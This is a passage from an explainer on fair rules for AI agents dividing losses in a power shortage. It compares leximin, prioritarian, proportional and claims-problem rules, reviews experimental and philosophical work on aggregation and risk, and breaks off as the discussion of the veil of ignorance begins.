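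Errors that change which district is worst off are far more serious, as with the earlier correction to D's figures. Suppose instead that C's welfare is really 15 units lower than the table shows, perhaps because the index misses widespread illness there. C then ends at 5 under Plan 4 and at 9 under Plan 2. Plan 2 becomes the best by leximin and Plan 4 the worst, although the figures for the other three districts haven't changed.

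The risk from measurement error grows with the number of parties. If 1,000 households all have a true welfare level of 50, and an index measures it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5, the lowest measured level will be about 34 on average. An agent applying leximin would give that household absolute priority over the other 999, although it is no worse off. Random errors partly cancel in a utilitarian total, but choosing the minimum tends to select large underestimates. Leximin also rewards anyone who can make their own position look worse than it is.

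The answer can also depend on whether agents compare districts or households. D is the worst-off district, but the worst-off household may be in A, where somebody depends on a breathing machine. Plan 4 takes 30 units from A on average, and that household could lose almost everything. An agent trying to protect the worst-off would therefore choose Plan 4 if it compares districts, but might reject it if it compares households.

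One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the agents' preferences circular. If the agents ignore differences of two units or less, D's levels of 10 and 12 count as equal, so C's level decides between Plans 2 and 4, and the agents choose Plan 2. Now suppose three other plans leave two districts at 10 and 30, at 12 and 25, or at 14 and 20. The agents prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, because the lowest levels count as tied and the higher levels decide. But they also prefer the third to the first, because 14 is more than two units above 10. If other agents proposed these plans in pairs, the order of the proposals would determine which plan the agents adopted.

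## Whether to judge losses or the positions they leave people in

Leximin protects the party that ends up worst off. Agents could instead protect the party that loses most, measuring losses either in units of welfare or as a share of what each party had before. Each of these three rules selects a different plan.

| | Largest loss | Largest loss as a share of the baseline | Lowest final level |
|---|---|---|---|
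| Plan 1 | 6 (C and D) | 50% (D) | 6 |
| Plan 2 | 8 (A) | 20% (C) | 10 |
| Plan 3 | 10 (A) | 50% (D) | 6 |
| Plan 4 | 30 (A) | 33% (C) | 12 |

Minimizing the largest loss leads to Plan 1, although that plan puts the whole loss on the two poorest districts. Minimizing the largest proportional loss leads to Plan 2, and leximin over final positions leads to Plan 4.

Utilitarians can ignore this dispute, because the plan with the smallest total loss always leaves the largest total.

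One reason to judge losses is that people build their lives around what they have. Gaertner, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *Against the proportionality principle*, note that people are highly sensitive to a fall below a status quo they have achieved. But a welfare level measures how well off a party is, all things considered, so A's figure of 70 under Plan 4 should already include the distress of falling from 100. The remaining argument for judging losses is that A's residents are entitled to what they had.

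Agents that judge losses also have to decide when to reset the baseline, whereas agents that judge final positions don't need one. Suppose agents that judge losses adopt Plan 1, then face a second shortage with the same four sets of losses to choose from. If they measure losses from the new levels, they choose Plan 1 again and D falls from 6 to 0. If they measure from the original levels, Plans 1, 2 and 3 all bring the largest cumulative loss to 12, so they choose Plan 2 because its second-largest cumulative loss is the smallest of the three.

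### The claims problem

Economists study entitlements of this kind through the claims problem, in which several parties have claims on an estate too small to satisfy them all. Barry O'Neill formalized it in 1982. If each party's claim is its baseline and the estate is what remains after a shortage, a rule for dividing the estate also determines how much each party loses.

*Historical claims problems* (2025) describes four prominent rules:

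- The proportional rule gives every party the same fraction of its claim.
- Constrained equal awards gives every party the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim.
- Constrained equal losses makes the losses as equal as possible, except that nobody ends up with less than nothing.
- The Talmud rule combines the two constrained rules. While the estate is less than half the total claims, it equalises awards but gives nobody more than half their claim. Beyond that point, it equalises losses but takes no more than half of anyone's claim.

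Suppose the claims are 100, 200 and 300 and the estate is 200. The table shows what each party receives, with its loss in brackets.

| | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 (−66.7) | 66.7 (−133.3) | 100 (−200) |
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 (−33.3) | 66.7 (−133.3) | 66.7 (−233.3) |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 (−100) | 50 (−150) | 150 (−150) |
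| Talmud | 50 (−50) | 75 (−125) | 75 (−225) |

When the total loss is fixed, three of these rules correspond to the three approaches in the outage example. Constrained equal losses minimizes the largest loss, the proportional rule minimizes the largest proportional loss, and constrained equal awards maximizes the lowest position. If the agents had to take 22 units from the four districts and could divide them freely, constrained equal losses would take 5.5 from each, the proportional rule would take about 11% from each, and constrained equal awards would take all 22 from A.

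The Talmud's division of 50, 75 and 75 puzzled scholars for nearly two thousand years, according to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026). Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler explained it in 1985 using another Talmudic case, in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three-quarters. The same reasoning works for each pair in the table. For example, the parties with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller claimant concedes the 25 it doesn't claim, and they split the other 100 equally, so the smaller claimant gets 50 and the larger gets 75.

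The rules differ in how far they treat people as entitled to the baseline. Under constrained equal awards, a claim only limits how much a person can receive, so someone claiming 300 gets no more than someone claiming 100 until the smaller claim is paid in full. Constrained equal losses treats the baseline as belonging to each party and requires everyone to give up the same amount, even if that leaves the smallest claimant with nothing. The proportional rule treats every unit of every claim as equally valid. The Talmud rule gives each person at most half their claim when the estate is small and at least half when it is large.

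The proportional rule has a practical advantage for AI agents, because nobody gains by splitting or merging claims. Under constrained equal awards, the party with a claim of 300 could split into three parties with claims of 100 each and raise its total award from 66.7 to 120. Under constrained equal losses, the two smaller claimants could merge and raise their combined award from 50 to 100. Software agents are easy to copy, so a rule that rewards splitting would encourage it.

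It also matters whether a shortage gets worse in stages. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, note that only the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules satisfy a set of basic conditions that includes path independence. Under a path-independent rule, if the estate shrinks after a division, the result is the same whether the agents start again from the original claims or from the awards they have just announced. The Talmud rule is not path independent. With an estate of 400, it awards 50, 125 and 225. If the estate then falls to 200 and the agents treat those awards as the new claims, the parties get 25, 62.5 and 112.5 instead of 50, 75 and 75.

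The names of the rules can mislead. *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009) recommends constrained equal losses for taxation because it makes after-tax incomes as equal as possible. It has this effect because the paper treats the tax as the estate, so a taxpayer's "loss" is the income left after tax. In the earlier example, households with 100,000, 60,000 and 10,000 must pay 50,000 between them. If the tax is the estate, constrained equal losses leaves them with 55,000, 55,000 and 10,000. If the estate is the 120,000 that remains, the losses are the tax payments, and equalising those is harsh on the poor. The same rule then leaves the households with 80,000, 40,000 and nothing. An instruction to "equalise losses" is therefore dangerous unless it specifies what the agents are dividing.

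### When equal sacrifice means proportional losses

In the earlier tax example, equal sacrifice meant taxing every household at the same percentage because utility was logarithmic. A household that pays t out of y pounds then loses log(y ÷ (y − t)) in welfare, so all households lose the same amount only if they keep the same fraction of their money.

Other assumptions about the value of money give different results. If a pound is worth the same to everyone, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same sum. If the value of money falls faster than in the logarithmic case, the rich pay a larger share of their money than the poor. For example, if the welfare a household gets from y pounds is −1/y, the three households would pay about 35%, 24% and 5% of their money, instead of 29% each.

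This justifies proportional losses of money but not proportional losses of welfare. The figures in the outage example already measure welfare, so equal sacrifice would mean taking the same number of units from each district, however badly off. An agent that prefers Plan 2 because no district loses more than 20% of its welfare needs another reason, such as the prioritarian view that a unit matters more to a district with few. It also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If we add 300 to every level, the largest proportional loss is 1.9% under Plan 1 and 2% under Plan 2, so the agent switches to Plan 1.

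### Why harms are not benefits with the sign changed

John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains. It gives everyone something where possible, because a single gain of zero makes the product zero. The two obvious ways of adapting this to losses both fail, as Cookson and colleagues explain for the division of chores. Maximising the product of the losses gives chores to the people who dislike them most. Minimising it fails too, because the product is zero whenever one person loses nothing, however much the others lose.

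In *The Nash rationing problem*, Mariotti and Villar (2005) looked for a rule for losses that, like Nash's bargaining solution, doesn't require comparing welfare between people. They proved that no rule that always selects a single outcome satisfies the obvious restatement of Nash's axioms for losses. Their "Nash rationing solution" can select several outcomes. An outcome qualifies if, when the parties' losses are weighted to make them equal, no alternative has a smaller total loss under the same weights.

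Plan 2 qualifies in the outage example. Its losses are 8, 6, 6 and 2, so weights of 1/8, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 make every weighted loss equal to 1, for a total of 4. The same weights give totals of 4 for Plan 1, 6.25 for Plan 3 and 7.9 for Plan 4. A lottery that selects Plan 4 with a probability of about 57.5% and Plan 2 otherwise also qualifies, with its own weights. Its expected total loss is 41 units, compared with 22 for Plan 2, but the solution gives no reason to prefer either. Because the calculation uses only losses, it also ignores D's poverty, and Plan 2 would still qualify if D had started at 500.

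The difficulties increase when one decision applies to everyone, as in a power cut. Cookson and colleagues propose two tests of whether a group has a fair objection to an outcome. An outcome is in the "core" if no group has a fair objection to it.

The bounded-externality core limits how much harm a group can shift onto outsiders when it objects. The more an alternative would increase outsiders' losses, the more it must reduce the group's own. If the alternative would spare outsiders entirely, the group can object even though its own losses would rise. For example, half the parties can object if they could spare the other half all harm while less than doubling their own losses.

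The completion core gives each group control over a share of the probability that matches its size. For example, three parties out of four could choose what happens with 75% probability. They must assume that the other 25% goes to whatever is worst for each of them, and they have an objection to a proposal if they would still do better than under it.

Both tests have weaknesses. Cookson and colleagues show that the bounded-externality core can violate individual fair share, a modest requirement that each of n parties do at least as well as in a lottery that gives it a 1 in n chance of its best outcome and otherwise its worst. Suppose option A gives the first of two parties a loss of 1 and the second no loss, while option B gives them losses of ½ and 1 respectively. The only outcome in this core is to choose B for certain, so the second party is certain to get its worst outcome.

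The Nash rationing solution can also penalise large groups. If a landfill at one site would harm 99 people and a landfill at another would harm one other person, and each person's harm would be the same, it gives the first site a probability of 99%. The completion core gives that site 1%, which is much more sensible, although a utilitarian would always choose the second site.

A stronger fair-share requirement would reverse the odds, so that each of n parties faces at most a 1 in n chance of its worst outcome and otherwise gets its best. For chores that people can take on separately, picking one person at random to do everything satisfies this requirement. For public harms, it can be impossible to meet. For example, if there are three possible sites and each is harmless to only one of three people, someone must face at least a two-thirds chance of harm.

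Cookson and colleagues also prove that even the modest requirement of individual fair share conflicts with two other attractive conditions, symmetry and consistency. Suppose there are four districts, A, B, C and D, and four plans. Under each plan, a different district loses one unit and the others lose nothing. Symmetry requires an equal lottery over the plans, so each district expects to lose a quarter of a unit. Now suppose the only options are a plan under which A alone loses one unit and a plan under which every district loses a quarter. The second plan has the same expected losses as the lottery, so consistency requires the agents to choose it. But B, C and D are then certain to get the worse of their two possible outcomes, which violates individual fair share.

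The paper suggests giving up consistency and using a rule that always stays in the completion core. The rule measures how much better each option is for a party than that party's worst option, then chooses the lottery that maximises the product of these gains. In the outage example, it gives Plan 2 a probability of about 98% and Plan 1 the rest.

If losses are comparable, however, the proof may count more against individual fair share. Having four equally well-off districts each lose a quarter of a unit for certain seems perfectly fair. But the fair-share requirement would make the agents risk A losing a whole unit so that the others have a chance of losing nothing.

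### How people divide losses

Gächter and Riedl asked 59 students in Vienna what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division of a budget that had shrunk from 2,490 to 2,050. Two people had always divided the budget according to performance. In one version the better performer had previously received 1,640 and the other 850, and in a more unequal version the amounts were 1,980 and 510. On average, the students gave the better performer 65.2% in the first version and 75.4% in the second. The proportional rule would give 65.9% and 79.5%, and constrained equal awards would give 58.5% and 75.1%, so the average answer was closest to the proportional rule in the first version and to constrained equal awards in the second. But when Gächter and Riedl ranked the rules by their closeness to each student's answer, the proportional rule had the best average rank in both versions. They also described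 the rules to another group, in which 27 of 31 students ranked the proportional rule first in the first version, as did 19 of 29 in the second.

People who had money at stake chose differently. In a separate experiment, 40 pairs took a general knowledge quiz to decide who held the larger claim, then had 15 minutes to divide the smaller budget or get nothing. The better performer received an average of 57.3% in the first version and 58.5% in the second, much closer to an equal split. In a control experiment without claims, every pair that reached an agreement split the money equally, so the claims had some influence.

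Herrero and colleagues obtained similar results from impartial judges. They asked 164 students to act as arbitrators, and the proportional rule was the most common choice for 90% of them, although the description of the problem affected their answers. Another 300 students played games for money. In a game that rewarded players for choosing the same rule as the majority, the proportional rule overwhelmingly prevailed.

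Three other games in their study are more worrying for AI collectives, because the procedure largely determined the result. In one, whenever players proposed different rules, the procedure cut each player's claim to the most that any proposed rule would give them, then applied the rules again. The player with the smallest claim could force the constrained equal awards rule by insisting on it. In another, players first received the least that any proposed rule would give them, and the player with the largest claim could force the constrained equal losses rule. Play quickly converged on the result each procedure favoured. Developers who design a negotiation protocol for agents may be choosing a distributive rule without realising it.

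The proportional rule had much less support when Gaertner and colleagues made people share an actual loss. They ran 90 groups of four at five European universities. Members of each group started with 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros or pounds, and had to return a total of 10. They made proposals in turn until everyone agreed or 20 minutes had passed. The proportional division, which would take 1, 2, 3 and 4 from them respectively, made up only 79 of 675 proposals, and only eight groups accepted it.

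Most of the opposition to proportional losses came from the poorer players. When somebody else proposed them, the player with 5 rejected them 77% of the time and the player with 20 only 16%. But about half of the richer players' proposals took nothing from the poorest player, so they were not simply defending their own money. Across all players, the figure was 58%.

Gaertner, Schwettmann and Xu (2017), in *An Experimental Game of Loss Sharing*, studied 30 groups in more detail. Of the 21 that reached agreement, nine chose a division closest to constrained equal awards, which takes nothing from the two poorest players, 2.5 from the next and 7.5 from the richest. Proposals to put the whole loss on one person, or similarly one-sided proposals, often ended cooperation, and eight of the ten groups that received one never reached agreement.

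The poorest player had a veto and an obvious interest in paying nothing, so these results don't show that people think proportional losses are unfair. But the impartial judges faced a different question, because their scenarios described claims based on performance or debts, while most groups in the loss-sharing game received their money at random. The available options may also matter. Gaertner and colleagues report that in earlier questionnaires on sharing the burden of the financial crisis, students found the proportional rule much less appealing when they could also choose progressive schemes.

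All these experiments also concern money. People who favour proportional losses of money may do so because they believe such losses impose equal sacrifices of welfare. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether agents should equalise proportional losses of welfare itself.

### Who caused the shortage

Suppose district B caused the shortage by ignoring a request to save power. Many people would want B to bear more of the loss, yet Plan 1 takes nothing from B and Plan 4 takes twice as much from A. Both approaches seem to leave out an important factor, who caused the shortage.

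Someone who judges losses can answer that responsibility changes what B is entitled to. If the total loss is 22 units and B's conduct caused 10 of them, the agents could assign those 10 to B and divide only the remaining 12 among all four districts. This fits James Konow's accountability principle, which ties people's entitlements only to what they can control. Gächter and Riedl use that principle to explain the support for proportional division in their study.

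But the principle applies to how the districts got what they had before the shortage, as well as to who caused the shortage. If A is better off because past governments invested in its grid, its residents did little to earn that advantage, and the principle gives them no special claim to keep it.

Someone who judges final positions can treat responsibility as a matter of incentives. Penalising B now may prevent later shortages that would hurt D. This works well enough when B is at fault, because B can lose 10 units and still be far better off than D. It works less well when the worst-off party is at fault. If D had ignored the request, leximin would still favour Plan 4, and A would lose 30 units because of D's conduct. A defender can say that D's residents need protection whatever caused the shortage, but A's residents could reasonably object to bearing the loss every time.

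The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this question. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, found that claims strongly influenced negotiations even when they could no longer be met. But in the loss-sharing game, it made little difference whether players had earned their starting money in a quiz. In the London sessions that tested this, proportional losses made up an average of 23% of a group's proposals with the quiz and 17% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The quiz didn't noticeably change the final agreements either. These studies varied how people acquired their claims, however, and none of the players had caused the loss.

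Responsibility is even harder to assign when AI agents act for people. If B's energy agent ignored the request without the residents' knowledge, they had no control over the decision. Under the accountability principle, the agents should not take the extra 10 units from them, and the company that deployed the agent may owe compensation instead.

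## Many small losses against one severe loss, and risk against certainty

An agent that runs a large grid can often choose between a severe loss for a few people and a slight loss for many. Suppose it must either let district D fall from 12 to 6 or take one unit from each of some number of districts at 100. The table shows how many one-unit losses it takes to outweigh D's loss of six.

| Standard | One-unit losses needed |
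|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 7 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 0.5 | 21 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 69 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 826 |
| Sufficientarian, shortfall below 25 | No number is enough |
| Leximin | No number is enough |
| Sufficientarian, headcount below 25 | Indifferent, whatever the number |

With logarithmic weights, D's fall from 12 to 6 counts as a loss of ln(12 ÷ 6), or 0.693. Each fall from 100 to 99 counts as a loss of about 0.01005, so 69 of them together slightly exceed D's loss. Headcount ranks the two options equally because nobody crosses the threshold.

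Whatever the priority parameter γ, enough small losses outweigh one severe loss, as in Crisp's chocolates example. Even when γ is 5, about 1.8 million one-unit losses outweigh D's loss, and a national system could affect that many people.

### Whether the numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that losses to different people add up. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose no more than David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

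He takes the same view of smaller harms, holding that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. If none of them alone could reasonably ask a stranger to suffer severe pain to spare them a minor headache, he thinks they can't reasonably ask it as a group either.

Taurek also argues from ownership. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and a third party with no special obligations may do for David what David may do for himself. Taurek accepts that this implies a third party could save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, begins his reply with that case and asks whether we might have a duty to save the life even if the owner of the arm does not. It seems that we might, because people may usually refuse to make a large sacrifice, but a bystander who saves the life sacrifices nothing.

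The argument from ownership has little relevance to a public grid, whose operator has obligations to every customer. The coin toss is more relevant. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that a toss can be right even if numbers count, because giving everyone an equal chance may matter more than saving 1,000,001 people instead of 1,000,000. Tossing a coin is a reasonable compromise for near-ties, and accepting it there doesn't require a toss between one person and fifty.

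Comparing losses one person at a time can also lead to circular choices when three people are involved. In an example from *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012), Tom, Dick and Harriet have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 under one option and 3, 1 and 2 under another. An impartial observer should be indifferent, since the levels are the same in a different order. But moving to the second option gives Tom two units and costs the others one each, so a rule that avoids the largest individual loss favours it. The same rule then favours levels of 2, 3 and 1 over the second option, and the original levels over those. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's own view also leads to inconsistent choices. The four standards avoid this problem because they all ignore who holds which position.

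### The transmitter room and the speed limit

T. M. Scanlon's best-known case against adding up small losses comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Bertram (2006) quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving very painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left, for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

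In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to others by principles they could not reasonably reject. Each objection to a principle must come from one individual, and no viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's. Scanlon (2025) writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that developing a specific theory of this sort may have been a mistake. The judgement about Jones is persuasive without the theory, although Bertram jokes that most people wouldn't share that judgement.

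Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough headaches can be worse than a death. One death is better than some large number of mutilations. That number of mutilations is better than a still larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death is better than some enormous number of headaches.

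To resist this conclusion, we have to reject transitivity or find a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one. The step between death and lesser harms is the obvious candidate, but Norcross asks whether one death is really worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Under leximin, even the smallest steps fail, and under a threshold with absolute priority, the step that crosses the threshold fails.

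The argument needs the chain to reach headaches in a finite number of steps. If harms had severities of 100, 75, 62.5 and so on, with the gap halving each time, the chain would never get below 50. But ordinary injuries seem to form a continuous range, so it is hard to say where the chain would stop short of headaches. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, also argues that the main argument relies on a false assumption.

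Norcross then tries to show that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, but few people think it is wrong not to have one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. One possible difference is that nobody can identify the victims in advance. Norcross replies that if a few people survived a disaster in New York, a governor who killed them with a hydrogen bomb without knowing their names would act as wrongly as one who recorded their names first. Another possible difference is that the victims benefit from faster roads, but some are pedestrians, and others die from the extra pollution without ever going near a car.

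Carlson finds the analogy dubious, and most drivers do seem to differ from Jones in an important way. They accept a tiny risk to save time on every journey, which may be worthwhile for each of them, whereas Jones gets nothing from the football. The analogy is better for the pedestrians, who take the risk without the benefit.

### Adding only the claims that are relevant

Many people want a middle position. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgements that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm. He proposes a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, to explain both.

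*On Limited Aggregation* sets out a view in which everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agents add up the relevant claims on each side, taking account of their strength, and ignore the rest.

In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) bases the cut-off on sympathy. We can understand why someone might save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, but we can't sympathise in the same way with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

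Suppose the agents measure the strength of claims with logarithmic weights and count a claim only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A one-unit loss from 100 is only about 1.5% as strong as D's claim, so no number of such losses outweighs D's. A seven-unit loss from 100 is just over a tenth as strong, so ten such losses together outweigh it. A six-unit loss is just under a tenth as strong, so the agents would impose it on a million districts to spare D. This cut-off is as abrupt as the sufficientarian threshold, though Voorhoeve can reply that the line between relevant and irrelevant claims is vague.

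The more serious charge is inconsistency. Suppose the agents can protect only one of three groups:

- D, which would otherwise fall from 12 to 6, with a claim of 0.693.
- Ten districts that would each lose seven units from 100, with claims that total 0.726.
- A hundred districts that would each lose one unit from 100, with claims that total 1.005.

The agents protect the ten over D. They protect the hundred over the ten, because a one-unit loss is about 14% as strong as a seven-unit one and therefore counts. But they protect D over the hundred. If all three options are open, D's claim makes the hundred's claims irrelevant, and the agents protect the ten. If D cannot be helped, they protect the hundred. An option they would not take therefore changes which of the other two they choose.

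Voorhoeve defends the view using John Broome's idea of describing the options more fully. Leaving a relevant claim unmet differs from leaving an irrelevant one unmet, so protecting the hundred when D could be saved is a different option from protecting them when D is beyond help. This may show that a thoughtful person can hold the view without contradiction. It is less reassuring for agents that negotiate, because another agent could still change the plan by adding or withdrawing an option.

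The philosopher Joe Horton has pressed a related problem that fuller descriptions don't help with. In the original case, the hundred win against the ten. Suppose two districts like D are added to the hundred's side and only one to the ten's. The hundred small claims now compete with a claim like D's and become irrelevant, which leaves 1.386 on their side. The ten still count, so their side has 1.419 and wins. The additions make the hundred's side lose, even though it received twice as much additional support as the other side. Horton argues that versions of the view that avoid this result have another bad one, in which two losing groups can win when combined.

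Utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin agents never make these reversals. That is a strong reason not to use relevant claims as the working rule for a group of agents, even for people who agree with Voorhoeve about headaches and deaths.

### Judging prospects and judging outcomes

Another argument that many small losses can outweigh a severe one relies on risk. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that it is better for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for each of them to have a day-long headache. About five of those who ran the risk would die, which is worse than one death. Norcross therefore concludes that it is better for one person to die than for five million to have such headaches.

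The first comparison is plausible when each person runs a risk to avoid their own headache. It relies on judging the choice by people's prospects, while the second relies on judging it by the number of deaths. Someone who thinks these are different questions can accept both comparisons and still reject the conclusion.

Judging prospects (*ex ante*) means working out each party's expected welfare and then applying the standard to those figures. Judging outcomes (*ex post*) means applying the standard to each possible result and then averaging the scores. The two methods can disagree about Peter Diamond's coin toss, in which two identical districts start at 12 units each and the coin decides which one must lose six.

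Whichever district loses, the final levels are 6 and 12, and their logarithms sum to 4.28. Agents that judge outcomes therefore see no advantage in the toss. But the toss gives each district an expected welfare of 9, and the logarithms of these expected levels sum to 4.39. Prioritarian agents that judge prospects therefore prefer the toss. Leximin agents that judge prospects also prefer it, because the worse prospect rises from 6 to 9. Utilitarian agents are indifferent, because total welfare is 18 either way.

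However, prospects can't be all that matters. If the agents could put both districts at 9 for certain, the prospects would be the same as with the coin toss, but the toss leaves one district at 6. After the toss, the losing district's prospects are worse again, so agents that considered only current prospects would have a reason to keep tossing forever. To avoid this, they have to remember that the district has already had its chance.

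### Risks to one person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use risk to argue against the priority view. In their example, a young adult will soon have either a very severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and another would cure the slight one. The patient has to choose between them before anyone knows which impairment it will be. In survey data they cite, people tend to be indifferent between the treatments, which suggests that the two benefits are about equal. A doctor who cares only about this patient could then reasonably give either.

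Now suppose there are two patients, and the doctor knows that one will have the very severe impairment and the other the slight one. The doctor should help the worse-off patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the difference is that a possible gain can compensate a single patient for a risk, whereas a gain to one person doesn't compensate another. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits at low levels of welfare in both cases, so they have to favour treating the severe impairment even when only one person is involved. Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012) distinguishes two objections to the priority view, that it ignores justifications based on a person's own interests and that it ignores competition between different people's claims.

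Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies with the case of a stranger, Tom, who is equally likely to be at level 10 or level 80. We must choose between a benefit that would raise him to 20 if he is at 10 and one that would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Tom's expected gain is 5 units from the first and 5.5 from the second. Parfit would choose the first because, when we decide for someone whose wishes we don't know, we should be cautious about the outcomes in which they do badly. If Tom could tell us that he preferred the second, we should respect that.

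Parfit then adds a second man, Ted. One of the two men is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which. We can give 10 units to the worse-off man or 11 to the other. Each man has the same chances Tom had before, so giving the larger benefit improves both men's prospects. Yet Otsuka agrees that we should help whichever man is worse off. If Tom turned out to be that man and we hadn't helped him, we couldn't answer his complaint by pointing to his better prospects. Parfit asks why that answer would work when Tom is the only person involved.

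This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the feeling that people may be treated differently when they bear their own risks. Parfit therefore accepts that it can matter whether people bear their own risks, and tries to explain why with priority alone. In one case, Jack, who is 40, can have a treatment that lets him live to 70 or one that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. In a second case, the safe treatment lets both Jack and Jill live to 70. The risky one makes it equally likely that Jack dies at 60 and Jill at 70, or that Jack dies at 70 and Jill at 90. Jack takes all the risk and Jill gets all the possible gain.

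If prioritarians judge only outcomes, the case for the risky treatment is equally strong in both situations. Parfit suggests that they should also give priority to people with poor prospects. In the first situation, the treatment raises Jack's life expectancy to 75. In the second, it lowers his to 65 and raises Jill's to 80, so the case for it is weaker.

Whether it is weak enough depends on the weights. If we treat years of life as welfare levels and use logarithmic weights, the risky treatment is better in both cases, however much weight we give prospects relative to outcomes. If γ is 4 and prospects count a quarter as much as outcomes, the agents choose the risky treatment when only Jack is affected and refuse it when Jill would get the gain. Parfit's reply therefore works only for some versions of the priority view, and it requires somebody to choose the relative weight of prospects as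 well as γ.

Parfit also compares two imaginary hells. In the first, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years, or 1,500 years in total. In the second, a billion people each suffer it for one minute, or about 1,900 years in total. He thinks the first is clearly worse. Everyone within each hell is equally badly off, so a concern for equality can't explain his judgment, but priority for the worse off can. Voorhoeve's principle can too, since a minute of agony is trivial beside a century of it. The example therefore supports the priority view more strongly against egalitarianism than against views that limit aggregation.

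The dispute continues in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien, 2026), which discusses a newer case of Otsuka's that prioritarians can handle and egalitarians apparently can't.

### When the same decision comes up many times

Few agents make a choice like this only once. Suppose 100 districts each start with 100 units and face 100 shortages, with no recovery in between. In each shortage, the agents can take six units from one district or a tenth of a unit from every district.

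| Policy | Total loss | Final levels |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a unit from every district each time | 1,000 | All at 90 |
| Six units from one district each time, in rotation | 600 | All at 94 |
| Six units from one district each time, by lottery | 600 | 94 on average |

Nobody can divide the six-unit loss in a single shortage, but rotating it among the districts over 100 shortages gives each an equal share. Every district then ends up better off than if the agents had always spread the loss.

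A lottery gives everyone the same prospects, but it doesn't share the losses equally. On average, about 37 districts would lose nothing and about 26 would lose at least 12 units. The unluckiest district would probably lose 24 or more and end at 76 or below.

Repetition affects the utilitarian standard the least. Agents that follow it take six units from one district in every shortage, because six is less than ten. Whether the losses rotate or fall on the same district matters only if repeated cuts do more damage each time.

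As in the storm example, leximin agents do worse if they consider each shortage separately. They take a tenth of a unit from everyone each time and end with every district at 90, whereas they would choose rotation if they were setting a policy for the whole period. If rotation were impossible, their choice would depend on whether they judged prospects or outcomes. The lottery gives each district an expected level of 94, but it will probably leave some district well below 90.

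Under Voorhoeve's principle, the result differs even more sharply between a single shortage and the whole period. In a single shortage, a loss of a tenth of a unit is irrelevant beside a loss of six, so the agents spread the loss, however many districts share it. Over the whole period, each district would lose ten units from spreading and six from rotation, so the claims against spreading are now stronger and the principle favors rotation. Something similar may explain why people rescue Jones but accept faster roads, since a faster road saves a driver a few minutes per journey but a great deal of time over a lifetime.

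Prioritarian agents with logarithmic weights take six units from one district, then prefer to take the next six from another, because the first is now worse off. They therefore rotate the losses without being told to, provided they update the welfare levels after every shortage. If each agent works from the original figures, it has no reason to avoid a district that has already lost. The same substation may be the easiest to switch off every time, and copies of the same model are likely to choose it for that reason. After 15 shortages, the district it serves would be at 10 and all the others would still be at 100. Agents using the headcount standard would have registered a problem only at the thirteenth cut, when the district fell from 28 to 22.

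Rotation is also fair only because the districts in this example start at the same level and take turns. If the agents repeated Plan 1 in every shortage, D would never be spared.

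## What people choose when they do not know their own position

People who live in district D have an obvious reason to prefer Plan 4, and people who live in district A have one to prefer Plan 1. To keep such interests out of the decision, we can ask which plan people would choose if they didn't know where they lived. John Rawls called this choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, and John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in the 1950s. Both thought that choosing this way would be fair, but they disagreed about what people would choose.

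### Three answers from behind the veil

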